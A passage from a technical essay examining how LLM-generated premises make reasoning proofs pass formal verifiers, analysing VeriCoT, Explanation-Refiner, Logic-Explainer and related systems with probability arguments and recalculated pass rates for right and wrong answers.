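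The difference between a bridging conditional and a general rule is easy to lose when a formula is translated into English. Pastor and Oostdijk call the entailment requirement "nearly vacuous" on its own, because the bridging conditional always satisfies it. Where an argument appeals to a recognised pattern, such as relying on someone in a position to know, they require the added conditional to fit that pattern. But one of their simpler examples is a tweet arguing that a vaccine wasn't a "classic" one because a woman caught the disease she was vaccinated against. Their formula for the missing premise is the bridging conditional, which concerns only this woman, while their English version is a rule about anyone who catches a disease after vaccination. A single well-known vaccine could refute that rule.

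A premise worded as a general rule can also be tailored to a single case. "Whoever promises to return a book by Friday, nurses a sick brother all weekend and returns it on Monday does wrong" has the form of a rule, but perhaps only Ana has ever met its conditions. Philosophers of science have long argued about how to tell this sort of rescue from a real explanation.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that making a reconstructed argument valid is much easier than making it match the original. The paper describes GAAR, a system that rewrites arguments from newspapers, debate handbooks and other sources as premises and a conclusion. When an argument isn't deductive, GAAR openly adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Like the earlier system AAR, it revises each reconstruction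 until a constraint solver finds it valid and a model judges that it preserves the arguer's intent.

Both systems reached 100% validity. Ryu and colleagues then had a model compare other reconstructions with GAAR's for faithfulness to the original text. Excluding ties, AAR's won 21.4% of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that both systems use, produced valid reconstructions only 59.2% of the time when simply prompted for them, but these won 44.6% of their comparisons. So the judge found AAR's reconstructions less faithful than those the same model wrote without a verifier. One cause was that AAR often forced inductive arguments, which offer only probable support, into deductive form. A human expert agreed with the judge on 89% of a sample of comparisons, so judge error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. These results concern faithfulness to a text, so they are not direct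 evidence about a model's own reasons.

### How probable the added premises can be

Logic alone can't choose between the two explanations of Ana's case, but probability limits how confident anyone can be in them. If S and A entail v, then

P(A | S) ≤ P(v | S)

Here P(A | S) is the probability, given the facts, that every premise in A is true. To prove the inequality, split the cases in which v is true into those where A is also true and those where it isn't:

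P(v | S) = P(v ∧ A | S) + P(v ∧ ¬A | S)

Since the facts and A together entail v, the first term on the right is P(A | S). The second can't be negative, so P(v | S) is at least P(A | S). *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) gives the example that it would be absurd to think something is more likely to be square than to have four sides.

Suppose a reader who knows the facts is 60% confident that Ana did wrong. For that reader, any set of premises that proves she did wrong is at most 60% probable, and any set that proves she did nothing wrong is at most 40% probable. A reader who finds both explanations above highly convincing has therefore made a mistake, even though both proofs are valid.

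The bridging conditional reaches the limit exactly. Given the facts, it is true just when v is true, so its probability is also 60%. Its probability before we learn the facts can be higher, as an example from Eells (1988), *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, shows:

| S | v | S → v | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | false | 0.2 |
| false | true | true | 0.2 |
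| false | false | true | 0.3 |

The probabilities in the three rows where S → v is true add up to 0.8. But once we know that S is true, only the top two rows remain, and the probability of S → v falls to 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Learning the facts always lowers the probability of the bridging conditional, unless one of the probabilities involved is 0 or 1. Karl Popper and David Miller inferred from this that evidence never gives a hypothesis inductive support, a conclusion Eells rejects without disputing the arithmetic.

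Someone who rates an added premise in isolation may find it 80% probable largely because it is true whenever the facts don't hold. The relevant probability is the premise's probability given the facts of the case. Asking a model for the most probable premise that completes the proof wouldn't help either. Every such premise entails the bridging conditional and so can't be more probable than it, which means the request would favour the conditional, the premise that explains least.

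An explanation can still raise our confidence in a verdict if we have independent evidence for its premises. Let A be the case against Ana, and suppose the reader starts out 20% confident in A and 60% confident in the verdict v. Since A implies v, the probability of v if A is false must be 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The reader then learns that the owner of the book lives next door to Ana, which makes it much more likely that she could have returned it on time. If this raises A to 80% and doesn't change the 0.5, the probability of v rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The increase comes from the evidence about where the owner lives. If the reader had only seen a verifier accept the proof, A would have stayed at 20% and v at 60%.

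This calculation assumes the reader has already noticed that A entails v, but real people often haven't. Someone might firmly believe all three premises for other reasons and never have put them together. The proof would then give them good grounds for becoming more confident that Ana did wrong, but the support would still come from whatever made the premises credible beforehand. When a model has just written a premise because the proof needed it, there may be no such support.

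Longer explanations also provide weaker guarantees. Edgington defines the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability, and shows that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Two premises that are each 99% probable therefore guarantee a conclusion that is at least 98% probable. If each sentence in a 16-sentence WorldTree explanation is 95% probable, the uncertainties add up to 80%, and the proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 20% probable, though it may be far more probable.

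The essay *The Bottom Line* gives a more general reason to doubt arguments written for a fixed conclusion. In its example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with favourable signs. Because the conclusion was written first, nothing added above it can change how often such conclusions are correct. In the same way, if a model's verdicts are right 60% of the time, writing premises for all of them afterwards leaves that figure at 60%.

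dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that making a convincing argument is hard, and usually harder for a false claim. If so, the arguer's success is at least weak evidence. This is right as far as it goes, and it is why a loop's completion rate on wrong verdicts matters so much. But the difficulty can't come from the demand for a valid proof, which the bridging conditional meets equally well for true and false verdicts wherever the facts leave the matter open. It has to come from some further demand, such as that the premises be plausible, and from how strictly the system enforces it.

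### When the premises contradict one another

Contradictory premises make a proof even easier, because in classical logic they entail every statement whatsoever. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose a system stores the premises from both explanations of Ana's case. It can then argue as follows:

1. Ana did wrong. (This follows from the case against her.)
2. Ana did not do wrong. (This follows from the case for her.)
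3. Ana did wrong, or she stole the book. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. Ana stole the book. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first part of line 3.)

Nothing in either explanation was about theft, and the same four lines would prove any other conclusion. The definition of entailment gives the same result, because a counterexample would have to make all the premises true, and contradictory premises can't all be true.

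The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits this argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Contradictory premises have probability zero, which is never greater than P(v | S), so the probability bound doesn't detect the problem. But it does show that such a proof provides no support.

A verifier can check premises for contradictions by trying to derive a falsehood from them, as Faithful-Refiner does. If it succeeds, the premises have to change. If it runs out of time first, they may still be inconsistent, because no general algorithm can detect every contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large databases often contain conflicting information because of data-entry mistakes or multiple sources. A repair system that reused premises from thousands of earlier verdicts would face the same risk.

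Paraconsistent logics avoid explosion by rejecting some step in arguments like the one above. They let people reason with inconsistent theories such as Bohr's early model of the atom, which assumed that an orbiting electron radiates no energy but also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that it must. A verifier built on one of these logics could stop a hidden contradiction from proving every conclusion. It wouldn't remove the main difficulty, though, because the bridging conditional doesn't need a contradiction and works in any logic that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q".

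### What a reader can do with a completed proof

If the translation into logic is accurate and the premises are consistent with the facts, a completed proof shows that anyone who accepts the facts and the added premises must also accept the verdict.

This can make a disagreement much easier to pursue. Someone who thinks Ana did nothing wrong can go through the case against her line by line. The definition of promise-breaking is hard to deny. Whether she could have got the book back by Friday is a factual question that a phone call might settle. Most people would attack the claim that only impossibility excuses a broken promise, and they could use the surgeon example to do so.

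Whether the model itself applies these premises is a separate question. Even as an argument, a proof gives readers something new to examine only if its premises go beyond the bridging conditional, which states that if the facts hold, so does the verdict. For a reader who accepts the facts, denying that conditional is the same as denying the verdict.

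## Where the added premises come from and how they are screened

A premise that a model added only because a proof needed it gives the conclusion no independent support. A premise can give some if it comes from a document the reader trusts or passes a check that most false premises would fail. Explanation-Refiner and its successors don't label their new premises by source, but *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does.

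VeriCoT starts with a chain of thought that a model has already written and tries to prove every step of it:

1. A language model translates the step into logic.
2. The constraint solver Z3 checks whether the step contradicts the statements established so far. If it does, the step fails.
3. Z3 checks whether the step follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model writes premises to support the step and labels each as coming from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established statements, and Z3 checks whether the step now follows. If it still doesn't, the step is "ungrounded" and fails.
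5. As an option, a language model acting as a judge rates the premises.

A chain passes only if every step does. Feng and colleagues work through the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain of thought | Premise added | Label |
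|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Nobody's age is more than the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | Source document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | – |

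The premise about ages becomes age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), where x is a person and y is a year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, Charlie is at most 18. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it covers Charlie, and the conclusion follows without further premises.

Premise repair is most useful in cases like this, where a reader can look up the rule in the document and hardly anyone would dispute the premise about ages.

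But the solver catches less than Feng and colleagues claim. They write that if the chain had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", VeriCoT would have found a contradiction with the premise about ages. That premise only sets an upper limit of 18, though, and a ten-year-old satisfies both. Z3 would find the claim consistent but unproved, and the model would try to generate another premise. "Everyone who lives with a parent is at most 15" would complete the proof without contradicting anything already established. It would be added unless the model didn't generate it or the judge rejected it.

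### What counts as common sense

Readers can check a premise against the text if it is labelled as coming from the source document, but not if it is labelled as common sense. The model whose explanation depends on the premise also chooses the label.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples comes from SARA, a collection of questions about US tax law. Alice paid Bob $3,200 for agricultural labour in 2017. The question is whether section 3306(c)(1) applies to her employing him. The model is told only that this section applies to agricultural labour. One step in its reasoning is that the section covers all agricultural labour. To support this step, VeriCoT adds the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered, and labels it common sense.

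This premise is logically identical to part of the step it supports, so the step follows from itself. The premise for the opening step in Charlie's case was also a copy, but that was harmless because the question stated it. Here, the label is the only support for the copied premise.

The accepted premise is also too broad. Section 3306 of the Internal Revenue Code defines employment for the federal unemployment tax, and paragraph (c)(1) makes an exception for agricultural labour. The exception generally doesn't apply to large employers, such as those who paid farm workers $20,000 or more in cash in a single quarter of that year or the year before. The expected answer, that the section applies to Alice, is right as long as she had no other large farm payroll. But it is right because she paid so little, and the proof doesn't use the amount. The premise would give the same answer for a farm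 that paid its workers $30,000 a quarter.

The chain did fail VeriCoT's check at first, but for a different reason. VeriCoT couldn't translate the word "might" in a remark that there might be jurisdictional implications. The model then rewrote the chain without this cautionary remark but kept the overbroad rule, and the chain passed.

The judge screens out bad premises. Feng and colleagues note that without it, VeriCoT could include "the sky is purple" among its premises. For a premise from the source, the judge checks whether the text supports it. For a common-sense premise, the judge sees the context and the step that needs support, and decides whether the premise is acceptable. Across three collections, it found 87% to 96% of the source premises well grounded and 84% (on SARA) to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable. It also rated 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises as necessary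 for their step. That rating isn't always a sign of a good premise, since a premise that restates the step is also necessary if nothing else supports the step.

These ratings are one model's opinions of another model's sentences, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with them. In a further experiment, they let the model revise failed chains with or without the judge's ratings. The ratings made little difference to the share of passing answers that were right. That share was 90% either way on one collection, 85.5% either way on SARA, and 84% with the ratings and 86% without them on the third.

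VeriCoT states its premises, so a reader can object to a bad one, but other software can rely on premises it never lists. Feng and Hunter (a different Feng) use software that treats two phrases as the same statement if their numerical representations are similar enough. From "a tiger is walking in the cage" it can conclude that a tiger is moving, because "tiger walk" and "tiger move" have a similarity of 0.85 and the threshold in the example is 0.6. This has the same effect as adding the premise that walking tigers move, which is true. But similarity is symmetric, so the same score would also let the software conclude that a moving tiger is walking, even if it is swimming. A second model looks for pairs that contradict each other, but walking and moving don't.

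### How often wrong answers pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The questions came from ProofWriter, which contains small sets of invented facts and rules; BioASQ, which has biomedical questions with research abstracts; and SARA. The researchers also tested a version of VeriCoT that couldn't generate premises. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Chains that passed without generated premises | Chains that passed with them | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
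|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| SARA | 0.6 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| BioASQ | 2.9 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |

Without generated premises, at least nine in ten of the chains that pass would be lost, except on BioASQ, where the share is nearly nine in ten. Generated premises include facts taken from the question or the document, so this doesn't show that the model invented most of what the proofs needed. The versions with and without generated premises also apply somewhat different checks to each step.

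Unlike the experiments with Explanation-Refiner and its successors, this one includes wrong answers, so we can work out how much more often right answers pass than wrong ones. Feng and colleagues don't report this ratio. It is an original calculation from their figures, and for ProofWriter it goes as follows:

- Of all answers, 45.2% passed, and 94.1% of those were right. So 0.452 × 0.941, or 42.5% of all answers, were right and passed.
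- Since 75.8% of all answers were right, the share of right answers that passed was 42.5 / 75.8, or 56%.
- The remaining 2.7% of all answers passed but were wrong. Since 24.2% of all answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that passed was 2.7 / 24.2, or 11%.
- The ratio is 56 / 11, or about 5 to 1.

| Collection | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
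| ProofWriter | 56% | 11% | about 5 to 1 |
| SARA | 17% | 10% | about 1.7 to 1 |
| BioASQ | 26% | 21% | about 1.2 to 1 |

If half of all verdicts were right to begin with, a pass would raise the chance that a verdict is right to about 83% at a ratio of 5 to 1, but only to about 55% at 1.2 to 1.

The ratios for SARA and BioASQ are rough because few wrong answers passed. About 63 of the answers to BioASQ's 340 test questions were wrong, and roughly 14 of those passed. We would expect about 16 to pass if passing were unrelated to correctness, so the BioASQ result is not clear evidence that the two are related. On SARA, about 7 of 73 wrong answers passed, compared with 11 expected by chance. Only the ProofWriter result is clearly better than chance, with about 11 of 97 wrong answers passing compared with 44 expected.

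A likely reason for the difference is how much freedom the model has in choosing premises. In one ProofWriter item, the given facts and rules include that the mouse eats the tiger, and that the tiger visits the mouse if something eats the tiger. The sample contains only statements labelled true or false, and where the given facts and rules entail one answer, no premise consistent with all of them can prove the other. A wrong answer can still pass if a translation is wrong, or if VeriCoT never extracts the rule that conflicts with it, since VeriCoT compares new premises only with statements it has already established. Common sense adds little to such items, and the proof in the mouse example didn't need commonsense premises such as "the mouse and tiger are different animals".

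Biomedical abstracts rarely settle a question so strictly. As in Ana's case, a capable model can often write plausible premises for either side. The solver will then rarely reject either argument, so whoever judges the premises has to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The collections also differ in how long their texts are and how hard they are to translate. A better experiment would keep the questions the same and vary which premises the model may add.

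Revision also seems to make passing a weaker sign that an answer is right. When the model could revise failed ProofWriter chains, the share of right answers that passed rose from 56% to 73%, but the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 11% to 23%. The ratio of the first share to the second fell from about 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1. In the other two collections, this ratio moved in opposite directions, but the numbers were too small to interpret.

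Feng and colleagues also adapted Explanation-Refiner to the same task, using the chain of thought as the explanation and the model's own answer as the hypothesis. This is the closest anyone has come to running the missing test on wrong answers. On ProofWriter, about 16% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones passed. Explanation-Refiner wasn't designed for chains of thought, so a version tuned for them might do better. Still, its high completion rates on correct answers don't guarantee that it will reject wrong ones.

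### What the other screens remove

Like Faithful-Refiner, VeriCoT checks its premises for contradictions. One of its BioASQ examples shows what this check can catch and what it can miss.

The question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. One step in the model's reasoning chain was that large drug molecules pass through them, but an earlier step was that only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons can. VeriCoT had added the common-sense premise that these large molecules weigh more than that. Z3 found the contradiction, which a human reader could easily have missed.

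The model then rewrote the chain around Cx43, one type of connexin, and the new version passed. Its premises include the following:

1. Any molecule that passes through a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons.
2. Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.
3. Every macromolecule can pass through any Cx43 channel.
4. Every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.

If a Cx43 channel exists, as the chain's last step states, then any macromolecule could pass through it and would have to weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and at most 1,000 daltons. The premises therefore entail that there are no macromolecules. A solver reports no contradiction because no premise states that any macromolecules exist. The original conflict remains, and the solver would detect it if the premise "insulin is a macromolecule" were added.

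A contradiction check removes premises that can't all be true, but it keeps a false premise that is consistent with the others, such as "the sky is purple."

Faithful-Refiner's quantifier review targets rules that are too broad, a common kind of false premise. Leaving this review out raised the share of DeepSeek-V3's theories with quantifier errors by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the collection. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some errors remain even with the review. Because the review relies on the model's knowledge, it would miss the error if the model wrongly treated all agricultural labour as falling under section 3306(c)(1). It would also pass a rule so narrow that only Ana has ever met its conditions, since nobody could name an exception.

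Another screen removes premises that the proof didn't use. When Isabelle's automatic provers succeed, they list the sentences the proof relied on, and Faithful-Refiner drops the rest. This removes padding, such as the remark that mice and tigers are different animals. Quan and colleagues describe what remains as the minimal set required for the conclusion, but a conclusion can have more than one proof. If an explanation of Ana's case contained both "Breaking a promise is wrong" and "Returning a borrowed book late is wrong", either would be enough, and which one was kept would depend on which proof the software found. The screen never removes a bridging conditional that the proof depends on.

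### What human raters found

None of these screens directly tests whether a premise is true. For Explanation-Refiner, Quan and colleagues had people rate whether each finished explanation from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was factually correct and whether it was trivial, meaning that it only repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis.

They found no factual errors in the e-SNLI and WorldTree explanations. On QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained a false sentence. One such sentence was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false because snakes are tetrapods. Trivial explanations were rare overall and absent on e-SNLI, but they were more noticeable on WorldTree, where the explanations are longer and harder to repair.

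The error rates are low but come from very few cases. GPT-3.5 completed proofs for 44 of the 100 QASC items and GPT-4 for 55, so each rate reflects a single faulty explanation. One error in 55 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

A bigger limitation is that every verdict in these collections was correct. It is usually possible to find true premises for a true conclusion, but true premises can't entail a false one. If the facts of the case are true and the translation is accurate but the verdict is wrong, every completed proof must contain at least one false added premise. The rate of factually wrong explanations would then be 100%, instead of about 2%. So the ratings don't show how many false premises the loop would produce for verdicts that nobody has checked.

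By the same argument, a reliable test of whether premises are true, combined with accurate translation, would block every proof of a wrong verdict. But a judge that could reliably recognise false premises about tax law or cell biology might well be able to answer the original question without the proof.

The raters read English sentences, but the verifier's proof uses translations of those sentences into formulas. Any rater would accept the English sentence about natural disasters in the deer example, but not the axiom that the proof used in its place. To find that error, someone would have to rate the formulas or a literal translation of them back into English.

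### Premises the model may not have used

A premise passes these tests if it is true, comes from a trustworthy source, is needed for the proof and isn't trivial. It may still have had nothing to do with why the model gave its verdict.

In Charlie's case, for example, the document's rule covers children under 21, but the chain of thought refers to a child "who is 18 or younger". The model may have read the rule and narrowed it to fit Charlie, or it may have ignored the document and relied on a general impression that benefits for children stop at 18. Either way, VeriCoT adds the document's rule, Z3 confirms that the step follows, and the chain passes.

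If Charlie were 20, a model that used the document's rule would find that he qualifies, but a model that used a cut-off of 18 would find that he doesn't. Someone who read the verified explanation would expect the model to say he qualifies, and might be wrong. The added premise strongly supports the verdict about Charlie, but VeriCoT chose it for that purpose after the chain was complete. VeriCoT had only the text of the chain as evidence of how the model reached the step.

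An added premise can reflect reasoning the model actually did. A model that writes "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" has very likely subtracted 2005 from 2023, or done something equivalent, and the premise about ages may describe that quite well. But the screens give the same result whether or not the premise describes what the model did.

Dropping unused premises can even make an explanation less faithful. In the version of Ana's story where she spent the weekend at the beach, the model condemned her because the user had said that she behaved badly. Suppose its explanation included this reason alongside the premises about promises. The proof needs only the promise, the late return and the rule that breaking a promise is wrong, so a system that drops unused premises would delete the user's opinion, which was the model's real reason.

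In *NSF-CoT*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) score these two things separately. For each step in a chain of thought, they check whether the full context supports it and whether the particular facts the model relied on support it. They estimate which facts those were by counterfactual attribution, which looks at how the model's output would differ if the facts were different. In Charlie's case, the step about who qualifies would score well on support from the full context regardless of which facts the model used, but it would score well on the second measure only if the document's rule had influenced the model. The method traces only facts that appear in the context, so it can't show whether the model used a common-sense premise that isn't there.

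## Who sets the verdict, and whether it can change

VeriCoT adds its premises after the model has given an answer. In other systems, someone else supplies the answer, or the model may change it when the proof fails. A loop for Ana's case could work in any of three ways:

- The verdict is given. A user or an answer key supplies "Ana did wrong", and the model writes premises for it.
- The model defends its own verdict. It decides that Ana did wrong and then writes premises to support that.
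- The verdict is revisable. The model decides that Ana did wrong, but it may choose a different verdict if the proof fails.

All three cases could end with the same premises and the same proof, but we could infer different things about the model from them. If the model was given the verdict, the explanation can't describe how the model reached it, because the model didn't reach it. If the model chose the verdict, the explanation might describe its reasons. If the verdict could be revised, the search for premises may itself have affected the model's final verdict.

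### When the model is told the answer

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, explicitly give the model the answer. They start from 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked which statements support or attack which others. From these they took 420 premise-claim pairs, 140 for each of three labels. "Entailment" means the text uses the premise to support the claim, "contradiction" means it uses the premise against the claim, and "neutral" means the two are unrelated. For the entailment and contradiction pairs, DeepSeek v3.2 received the premise, the claim and the label, and wrote further premises to show why the label was right.

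In one pair, the premise is that landfills smell and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle trash. DeepSeek, told that the label was entailment, wrote six steps, which amount to this:

1. A bad smell is a sign that waste is decomposing poorly.
2. Decomposing waste gives off harmful gases.
3. The gases pollute the air nearby.
4. Polluted air harms people's health.
5. Harm to health shows that the waste is badly managed.
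6. Bad management makes landfills a poor solution.

The last step often more or less repeats the claim, so Feng and Hunter discarded the sixth step of every chain and tested only the first five.

Their software then translates the sentences into formulas, and a SAT solver, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, works out which label fits. DeepSeek gets no feedback if the label is wrong, so the process is a single pass. The solver found the right label for about 43% of pairs without added premises and 51% with one, peaking at 55.5% with four. Guessing would give 33%.

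Feng and Hunter's accuracy figures measure how often the label can be recovered after DeepSeek has turned it into premises. Accuracy normally measures how well a system works out the answer, but DeepSeek already had the answer. Suppose a teacher tells Tom that the answer to a sum is 12. Tom writes out some working, and Priya reads it and concludes that the answer is 12. Her success shows that the working conveys the answer, but not that Tom can do the sum or that the working is correct.

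DeepSeek wrote no premises for the neutral pairs, so the solver's input for them never changed, and it labelled 63% of them correctly throughout. The whole improvement came from the other two groups, where the share labelled correctly rose from about a third to just over half. If DeepSeek had also written linking premises for the neutral pairs, the solver would probably have found false connections in some of them. Someone with a new, unlabelled text wouldn't know which pairs should get no premises.

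Longer chains may also score better regardless of how good their reasoning is. In this system, a sentence without a negation becomes a list of small facts joined by "and", with no general rules. The solver counts such a claim as entailed if each part of it is similar enough to some part of the premises. Each extra sentence adds chances of a match, and a sentence that repeats the claim almost guarantees one.

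Researchers who evaluate explanations call this problem label leakage. *RORA* (2024) points out that an explanation which restates or paraphrases the answer makes the answer easier to predict without explaining anything. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers one remedy. As *REV* (2022) describes it, a second model predicts the first model's answer with and without the explanation, and the method averages the improvement separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't. The two averages count equally, so a large number of leaky explanations can't dominate the score. Discarding the sixth step is a much rougher remedy. In the landfill chain, step 5 already describes the waste as "badly managed", which nearly states the claim.

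In Feng and Hunter's earlier paper, from March 2026, the two-directional prompt contained no label but still fixed where each chain had to end. One of the datasets consists of short stories with a gap in the middle. In one story, Jane, a piano teacher, spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The dataset supplies the helpful premise that none of her students had a lesson that day.

Feng and Hunter measured how often the solver found an entailment when it should have. On the stories, the rate was 50% with no added premise, 52% with the dataset's helpful premise, and 62% with a single premise from DeepSeek. On a second dataset, of everyday arguments, the rates were 28%, 29% and 48%. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek's premises were so much better as reasons than the ones the datasets mark as correct. They may have echoed the wording of the claim more closely, which would make a system based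 on similarity more likely to find an entailment.

### When fixing the verdict is reasonable

None of this counts against fixing a verdict in advance when people already know it is right. We already know that the environment doesn't affect a bean plant's seed type, but a pupil may still want to know why. A loop that starts from the answer and finds true premises for it gives the pupil a sound justification. A mathematician looking for a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem also knows the conclusion in advance. We don't call the new proof a rationalization, because the mathematician doesn't claim that anyone came to believe the theorem because of it.

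Feng and Hunter can defend their work in the same way. They describe their aim as justifying a *known* relation between two statements, and they don't present DeepSeek's premises as the model's reasons for anything. The piano story also fits Peirce's pattern of abduction well, since we know how Jane spent the morning and want to know what would explain it.

This defence has two conditions. The first is that someone knows the answer by other means. In the landfill example, the experts knew only that the writer offered the smell as a reason against landfills. They didn't know that landfills are bad, and DeepSeek's chain is no evidence that they are. The chain shows one set of assumptions that would connect the writer's premise to the claim.

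The other condition is that nobody presents the premises as an account of how the verdict was reached. Suppose a bank lets a model turn down a loan application, runs a repair loop with "refuse" as the fixed verdict, and sends the applicant the finished proof as the reason for the refusal. This fails both conditions, because the bank doesn't independently know that refusing was right, and the applicant will think the proof explains how the decision was made.

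A verdict can also come from outside unintentionally. When the user in the beach version of Ana's story added "I think she behaved badly", that remark served as an answer key. The model's explanation then justified the user's verdict, though it seemed to defend the model's own.

### How an earlier answer affects a later one

When a model has chosen its own verdict, the premises it then writes may be the ones that led to that verdict. But the verdict is now part of the model's context, and several experiments suggest that this affects what it writes next.

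In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible.

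In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, so it wasn't just copying. A visible answer may therefore do the most harm on questions where the model is unsure, which are also where a good justification would be most useful.

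A visible answer can also affect how a model answers a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "yes" or "no" into a model's previous turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In all 22 open-weight models tested, the first answer shifted the second. The models hadn't chosen the first answer or been asked to be consistent.

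Something similar could happen in Ana's case. After answering that she did wrong, a model might become more willing to assert that she could have sent the book back with someone else, so a moral verdict would shape a factual premise. This is an extrapolation, because Armstrong measured yes-or-no answers, not written premises. Armstrong also found a possible remedy. Removing a single pattern from the model's internal activations got rid of most of the effect, with little loss of general ability in nearly all the instruction-tuned models, though it changed how two of them answered questions asked on their own.

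A model can recognise that new information undermines its verdict and still keep that verdict. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (*DERELAB*, 2026) gave models general rules about made-up things, asked whether a conclusion followed, and then added facts one at a time, some of which created an exception that defeated the conclusion. On one type of problem, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the defeating fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but changed its "yes" only 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 changed its "yes" 3.5% of the time.

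Letting a model reason at length before answering can help a great deal. On the same type of problem, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate with supporting facts than with defeating ones, but with extended thinking the gap was about one point. However, GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its gap was 67 points, so reasoning first doesn't guarantee that a model will revise properly.

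### Logic-Explainer: a verdict that can change

If a model tends to stick to its answer, a loop can at least allow that answer to change. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, a system built around GPT-3.5 that allows this for moral verdicts. The input is a one-sentence confession, such as "I crushed the frog", and the verdict is the moral norm it violates: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty.

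1. The model writes an explanation and chooses a norm.
2. The model translates the explanation into rules for a solver, which already has some general principles, such as that physically harming an animal violates care.
3. The solver looks for a proof that each norm was violated and keeps the proof with the best score. If this is the norm the model chose, the explanation counts as valid and the loop stops.
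4. Otherwise, the system keeps the sentences used in the solver's proof, if it found one. It gives these to the model along with the chosen norm, and asks for missing facts that would entail a violation of *that* norm.
5. The model then receives the enlarged explanation without the old verdict and chooses a norm again. The next round begins with this choice.

The verdict can change, but only from one kind of violation to another, such as from authority to care. The model can't choose a verdict that nobody did anything wrong, because every option is a violation. If the model were given Ana's story, it would have to label what she did as some kind of wrong.

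The solver is also lenient because it accepts words with similar meanings as matches. In the frog example, crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and the solver accepts "pushing force" as a match for "physical harm". The same steps would count nudging a cat off a sofa as physical harm.

Quan and colleagues tested Logic-Explainer on 166 easy statements and 145 hard ones. The label score in the table below is macro-F1, which averages performance across the six norms. Human annotators' labels are the standard. People scored 85.1 on the easy statements and 83.4 on the hard ones.

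| Rounds of repair | Valid explanations, easy (%) | Valid explanations, hard (%) | Label score, easy | Label score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 31.7 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 58.6 |

Over three rounds, the share of valid explanations rose by about 24 points on both sets. The label score rose by 4.8 points on the easy statements and 0.3 on the hard ones. Quan and colleagues also report larger gains, from 54.5 to 57.6 and from 54.1 to 59.1, but these are measured against ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so they don't show what repair added.

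On the hard statements, about 34 more verdicts had a completed proof after three rounds, but the verdicts as a whole were hardly more accurate. Many of the model's first choices were right, and repair may mostly have supplied proofs for those. We can't tell, because the paper doesn't report how many of the valid explanations supported a wrong norm or how often the model changed its verdict.

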